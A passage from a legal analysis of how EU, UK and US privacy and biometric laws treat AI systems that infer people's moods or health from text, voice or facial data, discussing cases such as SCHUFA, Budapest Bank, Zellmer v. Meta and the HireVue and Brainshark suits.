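The GDPR's accuracy principle is harder to apply to a mood. In *Nowak*, the Court explained that exam records could be inaccurate if, for example, someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts or the comments didn't record what the examiner thought. By analogy, the worker could have her score corrected if a colleague had written the messages or the software had stored 0.8 instead of 0.3. It is less clear whether she could have it corrected because she wasn't frustrated. She has a better case if the dashboard labels her "frustrated", which is a factual claim about her, than if it displays "the software estimates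 0.8", which is an accurate record of an estimate.

The employer will almost certainly have to carry out a data protection impact assessment before scoring workers' messages, because Article 35 requires one for processing that is likely to be high-risk. Under guidelines endorsed by the EDPB, processing that meets two of nine criteria usually requires an assessment. Scoring workers' messages meets at least three, because it evaluates people, monitors them systematically and affects people who can't easily refuse.

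Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025) lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The article would cover a system that automatically rejects applicants whose cover letters sound "hesitant", but it normally would not cover a score that a manager considers along with other evidence.

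Article 22 can apply to a decision even when a person signs off on it. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. A firm that sells mood scores to recruiters could also be making automated decisions if the recruiters nearly always follow the scores.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. A firm that uses a general-purpose model could find it difficult to give one. The model can write a plausible explanation of its score of 0.8, but that explanation is also generated text and may not match how the model arrived at the score.

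The Commission also proposed to relax Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that an early compromise among the member states dropped these changes.

### The Budapest Bank decision

The Hungarian data protection authority needed only the general rules to deal with Budapest Bank in 2022. The bank recorded its customer service calls and used software to search them for keywords and estimate the speakers' emotional state. It used the results to rank callers by how dissatisfied they seemed, so that staff could call some of them back. The bank wanted to keep its customers, prevent complaints and check the quality of its employees' work.

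The bank relied on its legitimate interests, but the authority found that it had not properly weighed them against the interests of the people on the calls. The bank hadn't told callers that software would analyse their voices, so they had no real chance to object. Its own impact assessment had identified a high risk, but the bank had done little to reduce it.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority stressed that the bank had to balance its interests against those of its employees separately, because their subordinate position made them vulnerable. The authority fined the bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000 at the time, and ordered it to bring its processing into line with the GDPR and stop analysing emotions.

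The decision was not based on Article 9, because the bank used the voices to judge moods, not to identify callers. A label such as "dissatisfied" also doesn't reveal an illness.

The decision is more useful for text because none of the authority's main objections depended on sound. The same reasoning would apply if the bank had ranked customers by the mood of their emails without telling them. However, the decision binds only the bank, and an employer who informed staff and documented a careful balancing exercise could try to argue that their case is different.

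### What the regulators want

In Joint Opinion 5/2021, the EDPB and EDPS called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and proposed a ban that was not limited to work and education. Lawmakers adopted a narrower ban, but the Hungarian authority cited the opinion as evidence that emotion recognition poses a high risk. Such opinions can therefore influence how authorities apply the GDPR's balancing test even where the AI Act allows a system.

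In October 2022, Stephen Bonner, deputy commissioner of the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned that emotion analysis technologies might not work yet, "or indeed ever". The ICO had not seen one that satisfied data protection law. It was mainly concerned with biometric systems, such as those that track gaze, faces or heartbeats. In its 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics, the ICO promised to set high standards for systems that infer emotions or intentions from people's physical characteristics or behaviour.

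The ICO's general guidance, which matters more for text, advises organisations to record inferences as statistically informed guesses, not facts. This would help with the accuracy of a mood score. When deciding whether an inference is special category data, the ICO gives weight to whether the organisation intends to draw it or to treat someone differently because of it. This approach is narrower than the one in *Meta Platforms*, which UK courts need not follow because the Court decided it after Brexit.

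The difference matters more since the UK passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lets organisations make significant automated decisions more freely, with safeguards, but keeps strict limits on decisions that use special category data. A British recruiter who automatically rejects "hesitant" applicants may be able to rely on the looser rules, but one who automatically rejects applicants with "signs of depression" probably can't.

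### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that the GDPR gives people too little control over what others conclude about them. The law mostly governs how companies collect data, although the harm often comes from the conclusions they draw. Wachter and Mittelstadt read *YS* and *Nowak* as giving people only weak rights to challenge an assessment, because the Court tied those rights to the purpose of collecting the data and left the quality of the assessment to other laws.

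They propose a new right that would require companies to justify high-risk inferences before using them. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or harms a reputation, is hard to verify, and is used in important decisions. An employer that scored a worker's mood from her chat messages would have to explain why messages are an acceptable basis for judging mood, why her mood is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is statistically reliable. The worker could then challenge the score as unreasonable, even if she could not prove it false.

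One reply is that the GDPR already requires most of this. An employer who relies on legitimate interests must show that the scoring is necessary and must usually assess its risks in advance. The Hungarian authority stopped Budapest Bank without any new right. The Court has also filled some gaps since 2019, particularly on sensitive inferences and the explanation of automated decisions.

Another objection is that a duty to justify inferences could make weak ones seem sound. A vendor might cite agreement with human readers' labels as proof that its scores are reasonable, although the readers were guessing too. Companies would also resist disclosing their methods, claiming that they are trade secrets.

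These replies are strongest for a label such as "shows signs of depression", which Article 9 already covers. They are weaker for "frustrated", because the worker then depends on a balancing test that her employer carries out and may never show her. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right would require him to justify the inference itself, including whether a few impatient messages are a fair basis for any conclusion about her mood.

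## Inferences in American privacy statutes

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so an American's rights over a mood score depend largely on her state. The privacy statutes of California, Colorado and Washington all cover inferred data, but they differ in which inferences they treat as sensitive and in whether a company needs consent to make them.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot for a heavier blanket. She types that she hasn't slept properly for weeks, rarely leaves the house and no longer enjoys anything, but she doesn't mention an illness. The chatbot, which runs on a general-purpose model, recommends a blanket and adds "likely depressed" to her customer profile, based only on what she typed. The shop then uses the label to choose advertisements for her.

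### Seeing an inference in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) defines personal information with a list that runs from names and purchases to biometric information. The list also includes inferences that a business draws from the other items "to create a profile about a consumer". The profile can reflect the consumer's attitudes, behaviour or "psychological trends", so a mood score easily fits the definition, whatever data it came from.

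Consumers have the right to see the personal information that a business has collected about them. Assembly member Kevin Kiley asked the Attorney General whether this right covers inferences that the business generated itself. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022) concludes that a business can "collect" information by working it out on its own, because the statute refers to information collected "about" the consumer, not only "from" her.

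In their view, a business must disclose any inference that it drew from information on the statute's list and used to build a profile. That information can be a public record that the business wouldn't itself have to disclose. The profile requirement excludes some trivial inferences. For example, a shop that works out a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel, then deletes it, has not profiled her. The label "likely depressed" meets both conditions, so the customer can ask to see it. If the chatbot had only replied sympathetically and the shop had stored no label, there might be no inference to disclose, though she could still ask for the conversation.

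Bonta and Lee accept that the shop can keep its algorithm secret as a trade secret, but it must normally disclose what it inferred about her. A business that withholds an inference has to show that the inference itself is a trade secret, and a blanket claim isn't enough. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, but they usually give the Attorney General's opinions considerable weight.

Since 2023 Californians have also had the right to ask for corrections. As under the GDPR, correcting a wrong name is much easier than correcting a wrong guess about someone's mind. Under an amendment in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. If the shop trained a model on its customer profiles and the model could reproduce this customer's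 label, deleting the label from the database might not be enough.

### Neural data and health data in California

The CCPA gives extra protection to "sensitive personal information". A consumer can tell a business to use such information only for limited purposes, mainly to provide the goods or services an average customer would expect. The business doesn't need her consent first, so these limits apply only if she asks for them.

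California's Senate Bill 1223 added neural data to the sensitive categories from January 2025. *SB 1223*, an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the definition of neural data as information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" that is "not inferred from nonneural information". The American Academy of Neurology supported the bill, while the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it.

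Horiuchi describes a job applicant whom software has scored as emotionally unstable. In one version, the software uses neural signals recorded by a wearable device, and in the other it uses her writing and old posts. Under SB 1223, the neural signals are sensitive. The score based on them probably is too, since the legislature excluded only inferences from non-neural information. The score based on her writing and posts is not neural data, even if the two scores are identical.

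Wristbands are harder to classify because the definition is unclear about readings such as skin conductance, which rises when the nervous system activates the sweat glands. A manufacturer could say that its wristband measures sweat and only infers nervous activity. A consumer could reply that the reading measures her peripheral nervous system, because that system produces the response.

The chatbot's label is not neural data. Another sensitive category covers the contents of a consumer's messages, but Revision Legal's *California Neural Data Consumer Privacy Act* shows that it doesn't apply when the business is the intended recipient, as the shop was. The customer's best argument relies on a third category, personal information "collected and analyzed concerning a consumer's health". The statute doesn't specify whether this category includes health information that a business has inferred.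 But if an inference counts as information collected about her, as the Attorney General's opinion holds, a label of depression should count as collected health information too.

The exclusion in SB 1223 therefore matters more for ordinary emotions than for illnesses. An inference that someone is depressed can be sensitive as health information even if it comes from text. An inference that someone is frustrated doesn't qualify as health information, so its status may depend on whether the software used a brain sensor or a chat log.

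### Emotion in California's regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, has also written rules on risk assessments and automated decisions. Its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define "physical or biological identification or profiling" as automated analysis of a person's body or physical characteristics. The definition mentions vocal intonation, facial expression and gesture, "e.g., to identify or infer emotion", but it doesn't mention text.

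Businesses must assess the risks before they use personal information to train technology for this kind of profiling. Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision Making Technology Regulations* reports that the same duty applies to training "emotion-recognition" technology. The regulations don't define that term, but they list it with facial recognition and other technology that analyses the body, so a model trained to judge mood only from text is probably not covered.

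Other parts of the regulations apply to any kind of data. A business must assess the risks of processing sensitive information, which would include the shop's label if it counts as health information. An employer must also assess the risks before using software to infer things such as performance from systematic observation of a worker. That duty could cover an employer who scores all of a support worker's chat messages, even if the software never analyses her voice or face.

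An earlier draft would have affected the shop more directly, because it required a risk assessment for profiling people to target advertisements. The agency removed that and other requirements before adopting the final text in July 2025.

The rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 and cover only significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, so choosing an advertisement doesn't count. They also apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. For human review to count, the California Privacy Protection Agency requires the reviewer to understand the software's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter therefore can't avoid the rules by having someone approve every rejection without reading it.

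### Consent in Colorado

Unlike California, which lets people object, Colorado requires a company to get consent to process sensitive data, which under the Colorado Privacy Act includes data "revealing" a health condition. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules*, "revealing" covers sensitive data inferences, which are inferences that a company makes from personal data and uses to indicate, among other things, someone's religion, sexual orientation or "mental or physical health condition or diagnosis". One example in the rules is a company inferring from location data that someone visited a mosque and is therefore religious.

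Colorado law settles a point that the EU's Court of Justice has left open. A chat archive that never mentions illness becomes sensitive when someone uses it to infer an illness, not merely because software could do so. The shop's label is a sensitive data inference because the shop uses it to indicate that the customer is ill. The labels "frustrated" and "sad today" normally would not be, since neither is a health condition.

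The shop therefore needs the customer's consent unless it qualifies for a narrow exception set out in the Colorado Department of Law's *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data*. The customer must be over 13, and the purpose must be obvious to a reasonable consumer. The shop must delete the inference within 24 hours, so it can't keep a label in the customer's profile. It also must not share the inference or use it for any purpose it hasn't disclosed.

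A chatbot that used the inference only to adjust its tone and then deleted it might qualify for the exception, but probably only if the shop ran the model itself. The exception forbids sharing inferences even with processors, which are companies that handle data on the shop's behalf and would normally include the supplier of a hosted model. The shop could argue that it shared nothing because the inference arose on the supplier's servers, but that argument would fail once the shop sent the inference back to the model with the customer's next message.

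Colorado's rules also give consumers access to inferences, and they do so explicitly, so the right does not depend on an Attorney General's opinion. Amendments the department proposed in October 2025, mostly about children, would keep the rule on inferences.

### Brain data used to identify people

Colorado was also the first state to protect neural data, a few months before California. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) begins with a finding that neural data can reveal "mental states, emotions, and cognitive functioning". The operative text is narrower. It adds only "biological data", which include neural data, to the list of sensitive data, and defines them as measurements of the body that a company uses, or intends to use, "for identification purposes".

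Suppose a headband reads its wearer's brain waves to tell her when she is anxious, but never to identify her. If neural data are a kind of biological data under Colorado's law, the identification limit applies and the readings are not sensitive. The bill would then not cover the use its findings describe. Hunton's *Colorado Amends Privacy Act with H.B. 1058* points out that the separate definition of neural data contains no such limit.

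The findings support protecting the headband's readings. They list biological data and neural data as separate additions to the law, and they describe every brain as unique, so neural data may always be linked to a person. But findings don't override the operative text, and a manufacturer could reasonably argue that if the legislature didn't want the limit to apply, it should have written the limit differently. Under either reading, typed messages are not neural data in Colorado, because nobody measured the customer's nervous system to obtain them.

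### Washington's health data law

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) covers the chatbot's label most clearly. It protects information that identifies a consumer's physical or mental health status, including information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" by any means, such as "algorithms or machine learning". It also defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", which removes the doubt that Kiley raised in California.

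The Washington State Attorney General's Office explains in its guidance, *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), that information about a toilet paper purchase is ordinarily not health data, but inferences about someone's health drawn from their purchases can be.

A company may collect health data only with consent or as far as necessary to provide something the consumer requested. The customer asked for a blanket, and the shop didn't need to label her depressed to sell her one. If she had asked which lamp might help with her winter depression, the chatbot could have used that information to answer, but the shop would still have needed her consent to use it for advertising.

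The shop must get consent before the chatbot makes the inference, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Because the shop can't know what a customer will type, it would have to ask everyone in advance or, more sensibly, configure the chatbot not to label people's health at all.

It is less clear whether the Act covers the label "sad". The Act's list of health information includes symptoms, so a long record of sadness might count, as it might under the GDPR. If the customer had phoned the shop, a recording of the call could have counted even without a label for her mood, because the Act treats biometric data as health data, and biometric data includes recordings from which software can extract an identifying template.

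Washington also lets individuals sue, while Colorado's privacy act does not and California's allows it only after certain data breaches. Any violation of the My Health My Data Act counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, but plaintiffs suing under that law must show an injury to their "business or property". A customer who is only upset about the label may not have such an injury. Her case would be stronger if the shop had used the label to charge her more.

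### Workers and small shops

The results differ for workers. The CCPA has fully covered employees since 2023, so a Californian support worker can ask her employer for the frustration scores that software gave her. Colorado's privacy act and Washington's health data law both exclude people acting in an employment context, so neither would cover a worker even if her employer had labelled her depressed.

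Colorado made one exception in a 2024 amendment that requires employers, in many cases, to get consent before collecting biometric identifiers. Byte Back's *New Colorado Privacy Act Rules Adopted* (2024) notes that this was the first time the act had given employees any rights. The amendment could help a worker whose employer makes a voiceprint of her, but not one whose employer has a model read her messages.

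In California and Colorado, coverage also depends on the size of the shop. The CCPA generally applies to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, and to smaller ones that trade in the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado's threshold is normally 100,000 consumers a year, or 25,000 if the company also profits from selling data. An independent shop with 5,000 customers would usually be exempt in both states. In Washington it has the same duties as a large chain, and only got three extra months to comply, until June 2024.

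### The Federal Trade Commission and enforcement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, can act in every state under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In May 2023 its commissioners voted unanimously to explain how they would apply Section 5 to biometric information. *FTC Adopts Policy Statement on Biometric Data* (2023) quotes their broad definition of such information, which covers traits "of or relating to an identified or identifiable person's body".

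BCLP's *FTC Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Technology* (2023) adds that the definition includes voices, typing patterns and data derived from them, if it is reasonably possible to identify the person. A frustration score derived from a named worker's voice would therefore seem to be biometric information itself, while one derived from the content of her messages would not.

The present influence of the FTC's *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act* is uncertain. The statement is still on the FTC's website, but the page lists Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, who wrote it, as former commissioners. Their successors could ignore or withdraw it without changing the law, because it only describes how the Commission meant to use powers it already had.

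Those powers don't depend on biometric data. If the shop promised not to profile its customers and then labelled them depressed, the promise would be deceptive even if the chatbot used only text. In 2023 the FTC obtained $7.8 million from BetterHelp, an online therapy company, after accusing it of sharing customers' health information with advertisers despite promising to keep it private.

State enforcement has also reached information that only suggests an illness. In July 2025 California's Attorney General announced a $1.55 million settlement with the health information website Healthline. He accused it of, among other things, sharing with advertisers the titles of articles people had read, some of which suggested that the reader had just received a diagnosis. The first known private suit under Washington's health data law, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data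 from phone apps. Neither case involved software that judged someone's mental state from her own words, so they offer only indirect guidance on the chatbot's label. The Healthline case is closer, because a list of article titles, like the customer's messages, can suggest an illness that the person never said she had.

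## Lawsuits under biometric privacy statutes

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) lets people sue companies for a fixed sum, and some have used it against companies whose software scored their emotions. The act doesn't regulate emotion inference itself, so their suits have to concern a face scan or voiceprint.

### What the Illinois act requires

Illinois passed the act in 2008 in response to the risk of identity theft. A person can replace a stolen card number but not a stolen fingerprint, and the Illinois General Assembly (2008) found that worry about this was keeping many people from transactions that used biometrics.

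The act protects the biometric identifiers on its closed list, such as voiceprints and scans of face geometry. It also protects "biometric information", meaning information based on one of those identifiers and "used to identify an individual". An example is the code a time clock makes from a worker's fingerprint to recognise her.

Before a private company collects either kind of data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a retention policy and delete the data once they have served their purpose or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from them, and it usually needs consent to share them.

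A successful plaintiff can receive $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or her actual losses if they are higher. She doesn't have to prove harm. ArentFox Schiff's *Class Action Year in Review* explains that the Illinois Supreme Court allows suits over purely technical violations.

In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court held that a company violates the act every time it scans someone without consent. If call-centre software had made a voiceprint of a worker on 40 calls a day for 200 days, the 8,000 violations would have come to $8 million in damages, at $1,000 each.

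The legislature changed this in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits only one violation. The amendment, quoted in Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*, allows that person "at most, one recovery" for it. The call-centre worker's maximum for negligence falls to $1,000. A company whose software scanned both her face and her voice might still owe her two payments, since those are different identifiers.

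Trial judges disagreed about whether the change applied to pending suits. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, decided in *Clay v. Union Pacific* on 1 April 2026 that it does. One of the court's main reasons, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), was that the legislature amended the section on damages but not the companies' duties. The court also described the fixed sums as maximums, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, so a judge can award less. Illinois's state appeals courts, which are free to disagree, had not ruled on the question when Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* appeared.

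Large class actions remain expensive even if each person is paid only once. In 2025 a federal judge certified a class of 1.2 million users of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa (discussed in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, 2025). At $1,000 each, their claims could be worth $1.2 billion.

### The scan and the score

When software infers a worker's mood from a video, its measurements of her face may count as a scan of face geometry. The label it produces, such as "frustrated, 0.8", is not on the act's list of biometric identifiers. It isn't biometric information either, because nobody uses it to identify her.

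The company could therefore delete the scan the same day and keep the score for ten years without breaking the retention rule. It could also send the score to her employer without the consent it would need to send the scan. If she signs the release, the act does not limit what her employer does with the result.

The act still gives her some protection against secret emotion inference. The company must state its specific purpose before it scans her face, so a notice that mentions only "video quality" would not be enough if the real purpose were to score her mood.

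### Sales videos and job interviews

Brainshark, a Massachusetts company, sold software for coaching sales staff. According to Lori Wilk's complaint in *Wilk v. Brainshark, Inc.* (2021), the software analysed a seller's face for eight emotions in each second of a video. A manager might learn that a presentation was 95% happiness, 2% sadness and 3% contempt. Wilk had uploaded about six videos at her employer's request, and she alleged that Brainshark never asked for her written consent to scan her face.

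Brainshark replied that it had collected only videos, which it compared to photographs, and the act excludes photographs. The Northern District of Illinois rejected this argument in *Wilk v. Brainshark, Inc.* (2022), reading the exclusion to cover only photographs used for purposes such as scientific testing. That reading is strained, because the words about testing seem to describe only the "human biological samples" that come just before them. But Brainshark would probably have lost the point anyway, since Wilk was complaining about the scan it made from her videos.

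The court then treated a scan of facial features as a biometric identifier without asking whether the scan could identify anyone. It also rejected Brainshark's claim that the act violates the constitutional right to free speech. The case could continue, but the court only assumed that Wilk's allegations were true, as courts do at this early stage. There appears to be no published judgment on whether they were.

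HireVue sells software for video interviews. In *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.*, six applicants alleged that the company had scanned their faces to assess, among other things, their emotional intelligence and personality. Their complaint cited a company statement that facial expressions could make up 29% of a candidate's "employability score".

In *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.* (2024), HireVue argued that these scans were not biometric identifiers. Judge Jeremy Daniel of the Northern District of Illinois answered that the statute lists face geometry and that the applicants had alleged HireVue collected theirs, which was enough at this stage of the case. HireVue also pointed to a separate Illinois law on the use of AI to analyse applicants' videos, but the judge saw no reason a company couldn't comply with both. He dismissed only the claim that HireVue had profited from the applicants' data, because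 its customers had paid for the software, not the data.

HireVue said that only one of the six had been assessed by the software in question. The judge couldn't consider that when deciding whether the complaint stated a valid claim, though it might have mattered later. He refused a second request to dismiss the case in late 2025. Two months afterwards, in January 2026, the three remaining applicants dropped it, as Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reports. No court decided whether HireVue's scans could identify anyone. (In Massachusetts, an applicant challenged HireVue interviews under a lie-detector law instead, in *Baker v. CVS*.)

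HireVue announced in January 2021 that it was giving up facial analysis, partly because its software could now extract so much from applicants' words that analyzing their faces added little. Such a change can remove an employer's risk of a face-scan claim while leaving the assessment much the same.

### Drivers, shoppers and meetings

Companies that monitor lorry drivers face similar suits. Lytx sells a dashboard camera that uses AI to predict distracted driving. The Illinois act applies regardless of what the software infers, so it doesn't matter whether distraction counts as an emotion. The drivers alleged that Lytx had scanned their faces without written consent or a public retention policy. Lytx denied any wrongdoing and settled for $4.25 million (Eckert, 2025). The class covers people who drove in Illinois with the camera between October 2016 and January 2025 (Willkie, 2025).

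A driver can also sue the employer. In March 2025 Judge Edmond Chang let a driver's suit against the trucking company Gemini Motor Transport continue, and declined at that stage to hold that federal road-safety law displaced the Illinois act (Bloomberg Law, *Gemini Motor Trucker Advances Suit Over Driver-Monitoring System*, 2025).

A software vendor may be able to rely on its customers to collect consent. Samsara, another maker of driver cameras, gave customers a sample consent form. Before it switched on its identification feature, it made them confirm twice that their drivers had signed. According to Ogletree Deakins, an Illinois state judge held in 2022 that this satisfied Samsara's duty to obtain consent, but he wrote no opinion to guide other courts.

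Shoppers have sued over "Smart Coolers", supermarket fridges with screens on their doors. The screens choose advertisements by a customer's age, gender and "emotional disposition", according to Privacy World's *2022 Q3 Artificial Intelligence Biometric Privacy Report* (2022). They resemble the billboard at Piccadilly Circus, and the company has the same obvious defence, that a fridge can register a shopper as looking cheerful without identifying him.

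In her *Fireflies.ai Complaint* (2025), Katelin Cruz objects to a meeting assistant that another participant had switched on in an online meeting in November 2025. The complaint concerns her voice data and the risk of identity theft, not her mood. But the case could matter for emotion inference because an assistant that labels who said what has to tell voices apart, and may need something like a voiceprint to do so. If it then judges each speaker's mood from the transcript, the Illinois act could apply to telling the voices apart but not to judging the moods.

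The act doesn't cover some call centres, because it exempts financial institutions subject to federal privacy rules. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit extended this exemption to a vendor that supplied voice identification to a financial planning firm, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). An Illinois bank that scored its callers' voices as Budapest Bank did would therefore probably not violate the act, and its software supplier might be exempt too.

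### Must an identifier identify?

The main defence in these cases is that a scan which can't identify anyone is not a biometric identifier. The leading decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software found his face in each picture and turned it into a string of numbers called a "face signature". It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends to suggest whom to tag, and deleted it a fraction of a second after creating it.

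Facebook had no template of Zellmer because he wasn't a user, so the comparison couldn't identify him. The evidence also showed that nobody could reconstruct his face from the numbers. Mintz (2024) suggests that this second point strongly influenced the judges.

Zellmer had a good textual argument. The act requires biometric information to be "used to identify an individual", but has no such requirement for biometric identifiers. Its list of biometric identifiers includes scans of face geometry, so a scan should count whether or not it identifies anyone. The court disagreed because an "identifier", in ordinary language, is something that identifies. It added that everything on the list is unique to a person, and that Zellmer's reading would force Meta to abandon popular services or face endless liability.

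The argument from ordinary language is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislators often define a term so that courts don't have to rely on its ordinary meaning, and the Illinois legislators may have listed face scans because they considered all of them sensitive. Also, the Ninth Circuit sits in California, so its view of an Illinois statute doesn't bind courts in Illinois.

Judges there have reached different results. In *Martell v. X* (2024), a user of X complained about software that turns pictures into codes, or "hashes", to find nudity and other banned content. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (2024) reports that the court dismissed the case because he had not plausibly alleged that the software scanned face geometry, and because the hash couldn't be used to identify him. In a suit against Samsung, a trial judge held that it wasn't enough for a photo app to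 group pictures of the same unnamed face, according to Biometric Update's *Samsung gets one biometric data privacy case back into court, another dismissed*.

Courts did, however, allow the suits against HireVue and Brainshark to proceed, as well as one over truck driver cameras in April 2024 (Mealey's, *Class BIPA Case Over Truck Driver Monitoring Products Survives Dismissal Motion*, 2024). Duane Morris (2024) finds that courts are also split in suits over websites that let customers try on make-up virtually.

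The courts disagree partly because they ruled at different stages. In *Zellmer* the court had evidence of how the software worked, while the judges in the HireVue and Brainshark cases had only the plaintiffs' allegations. But evidence doesn't always settle the matter. On 30 September 2026 Judge Nancy Rosenstengel refused to end a class action over the "faceprints" that Apple's Photos app uses to group pictures by person. She had plenty of evidence but left it for trial to decide whether a faceprint can identify someone (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). The Ninth Circuit had relied on one of her earlier rulings in the same case. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that a federal judge in California similarly left open in 2026 whether Meta had obtained the plaintiff's voice recordings in a way that could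 identify her.

The Seventh Circuit could resolve the disagreement for Illinois's federal courts, but it did not do so when it had the chance in August 2026. In a footnote to *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated* (Lee, 2026), it assumed without deciding that Samsung's face templates were covered.

### Emotion software that stores no template

An emotion detector can measure the corners of a worker's mouth, report "frustrated" and discard the measurements a moment later, all without recognising her. Its maker has a strong defence under *Zellmer* if those measurements can't distinguish her from other people, but may have none under the approach in *Wilk*, because measuring her face is enough.

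The act restricts collecting an identifier as well as keeping one, and it applies however briefly the identifier is kept. If a vendor's measurements could have identified the worker while they existed, deleting them after a second doesn't undo the collection. In *Zellmer*, the deletion only reinforced a finding that the numbers couldn't identify the plaintiff even before they were deleted.

The employer usually knows who the worker is anyway, because she logged in under her own name. Morrison Foerster's *Getting BIPA Right* describes a similar argument in *Daichendt v. CVS*. The plaintiffs' first complaint failed because it didn't show that CVS could identify them from the data it collected, so they then alleged that CVS had also stored their contact details and could use them to connect each face scan to a person.

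This raises the question in the title of Ferrero's law review comment on *Zellmer*, *Identifiable to Whom?* (2025). One answer is that a scan identifies the worker only if somebody could recognise her from the scan alone, which would make her login irrelevant. Another is that a company holding both the scan and her name has the combination the act was meant to control. The first answer fits the word "identifier" better, but it would leave most emotion software outside the act, even where every score appears beside a name. The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by not requiring biometric data to identify anyone.

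For voices, much depends on the meaning of "voiceprint," which the act doesn't define. The word ordinarily means a pattern that distinguishes one speaker from another. Average pitch and loudness over a few seconds would hardly qualify. A neural network that learns its own features is harder to assess, because the numbers it uses to judge mood may also distinguish speakers, even if nobody designed them to. An expert could test this by checking whether the numbers can be used to match two recordings of the same person. The cost of such a test gives both sides a reason to settle before trial.

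It is also unclear whether the act covers general-purpose models that accept images. If a manager uploads a still of a worker from a video call and asks how she feels, the model turns the picture into numbers, but no engineer has programmed it to measure her face. The company could say that it processed a photograph, which the act excludes, and never scanned her face geometry. It could point to the Apple case, in which the judge removed the claims about cropped pictures of faces. According to Rijo, the software that made those pictures detected facial landmarks but did not map the face's coordinates. The worker could reply that the model must somehow represent the shape of her mouth and eyebrows to judge her expression.

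### Software that runs on the user's own device

A company must also control the data to have duties under the act. In *G.T. v. Samsung*, customers sued because an app on their phones made templates of the faces in their photographs. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit because they hadn't plausibly alleged that the templates ever left the phones or that Samsung could use them. It compared Samsung to the seller of an optical drawing aid, who has no control over the portraits customers draw with it.

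For the same reason, the act probably wouldn't cover a watch or phone that inferred its owner's mood without sending face or voice data to the maker. Brainshark couldn't have used this defence, because employees uploaded their videos to its service, which sent the results to their employers.

A company may control biometric data even if encryption prevents it from reading them. Apple argued that it couldn't read the faceprints that users synced to its servers. Judge Rosenstengel answered that a company controls data if it can lock, move or delete them. She left for trial whether Apple also controls the faceprints that stay on users' devices.

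### Texas and Washington

Texas and Washington also have biometric privacy statutes, but only their attorneys general can enforce them. Texas's list of biometric identifiers is almost the same as Illinois's, and penalties run up to $25,000 per violation. Texas obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 over face recognition and nearly as much from Google in 2025 over several privacy claims. Since January 2026, the Texas statute has exempted much of the development and supply of AI systems unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. This exemption should protect most emotion software. Washington's 2017 biometric statute is narrower. It covers only biological patterns used to identify a specific person, and excludes audio and video recordings and the data generated from them. A call centre that scored recorded voices would face more legal risk under the state's health data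 law, which defines biometric data more broadly.

### Why typed words fall outside these laws

None of the biometric suits described above concerns written words. Someone who sued in Illinois because a language model had judged her mood from her chat messages would have to show that the messages fit the statute's list of biometric identifiers, which doesn't include written text. The statute also expressly excludes "writing samples" and any information derived from them, which would include a mood score based on a writing sample.

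Proving that her style is distinctive enough for software to recognise her wouldn't help her. The Ninth Circuit pointed out in *Zellmer* that something can identify a person, as a photograph does, and still fall outside the statutory definition. The Illinois list doesn't include typing rhythm either, so the timing of her keystrokes wouldn't help her under that statute, although it can be biometric data under the AI Act.

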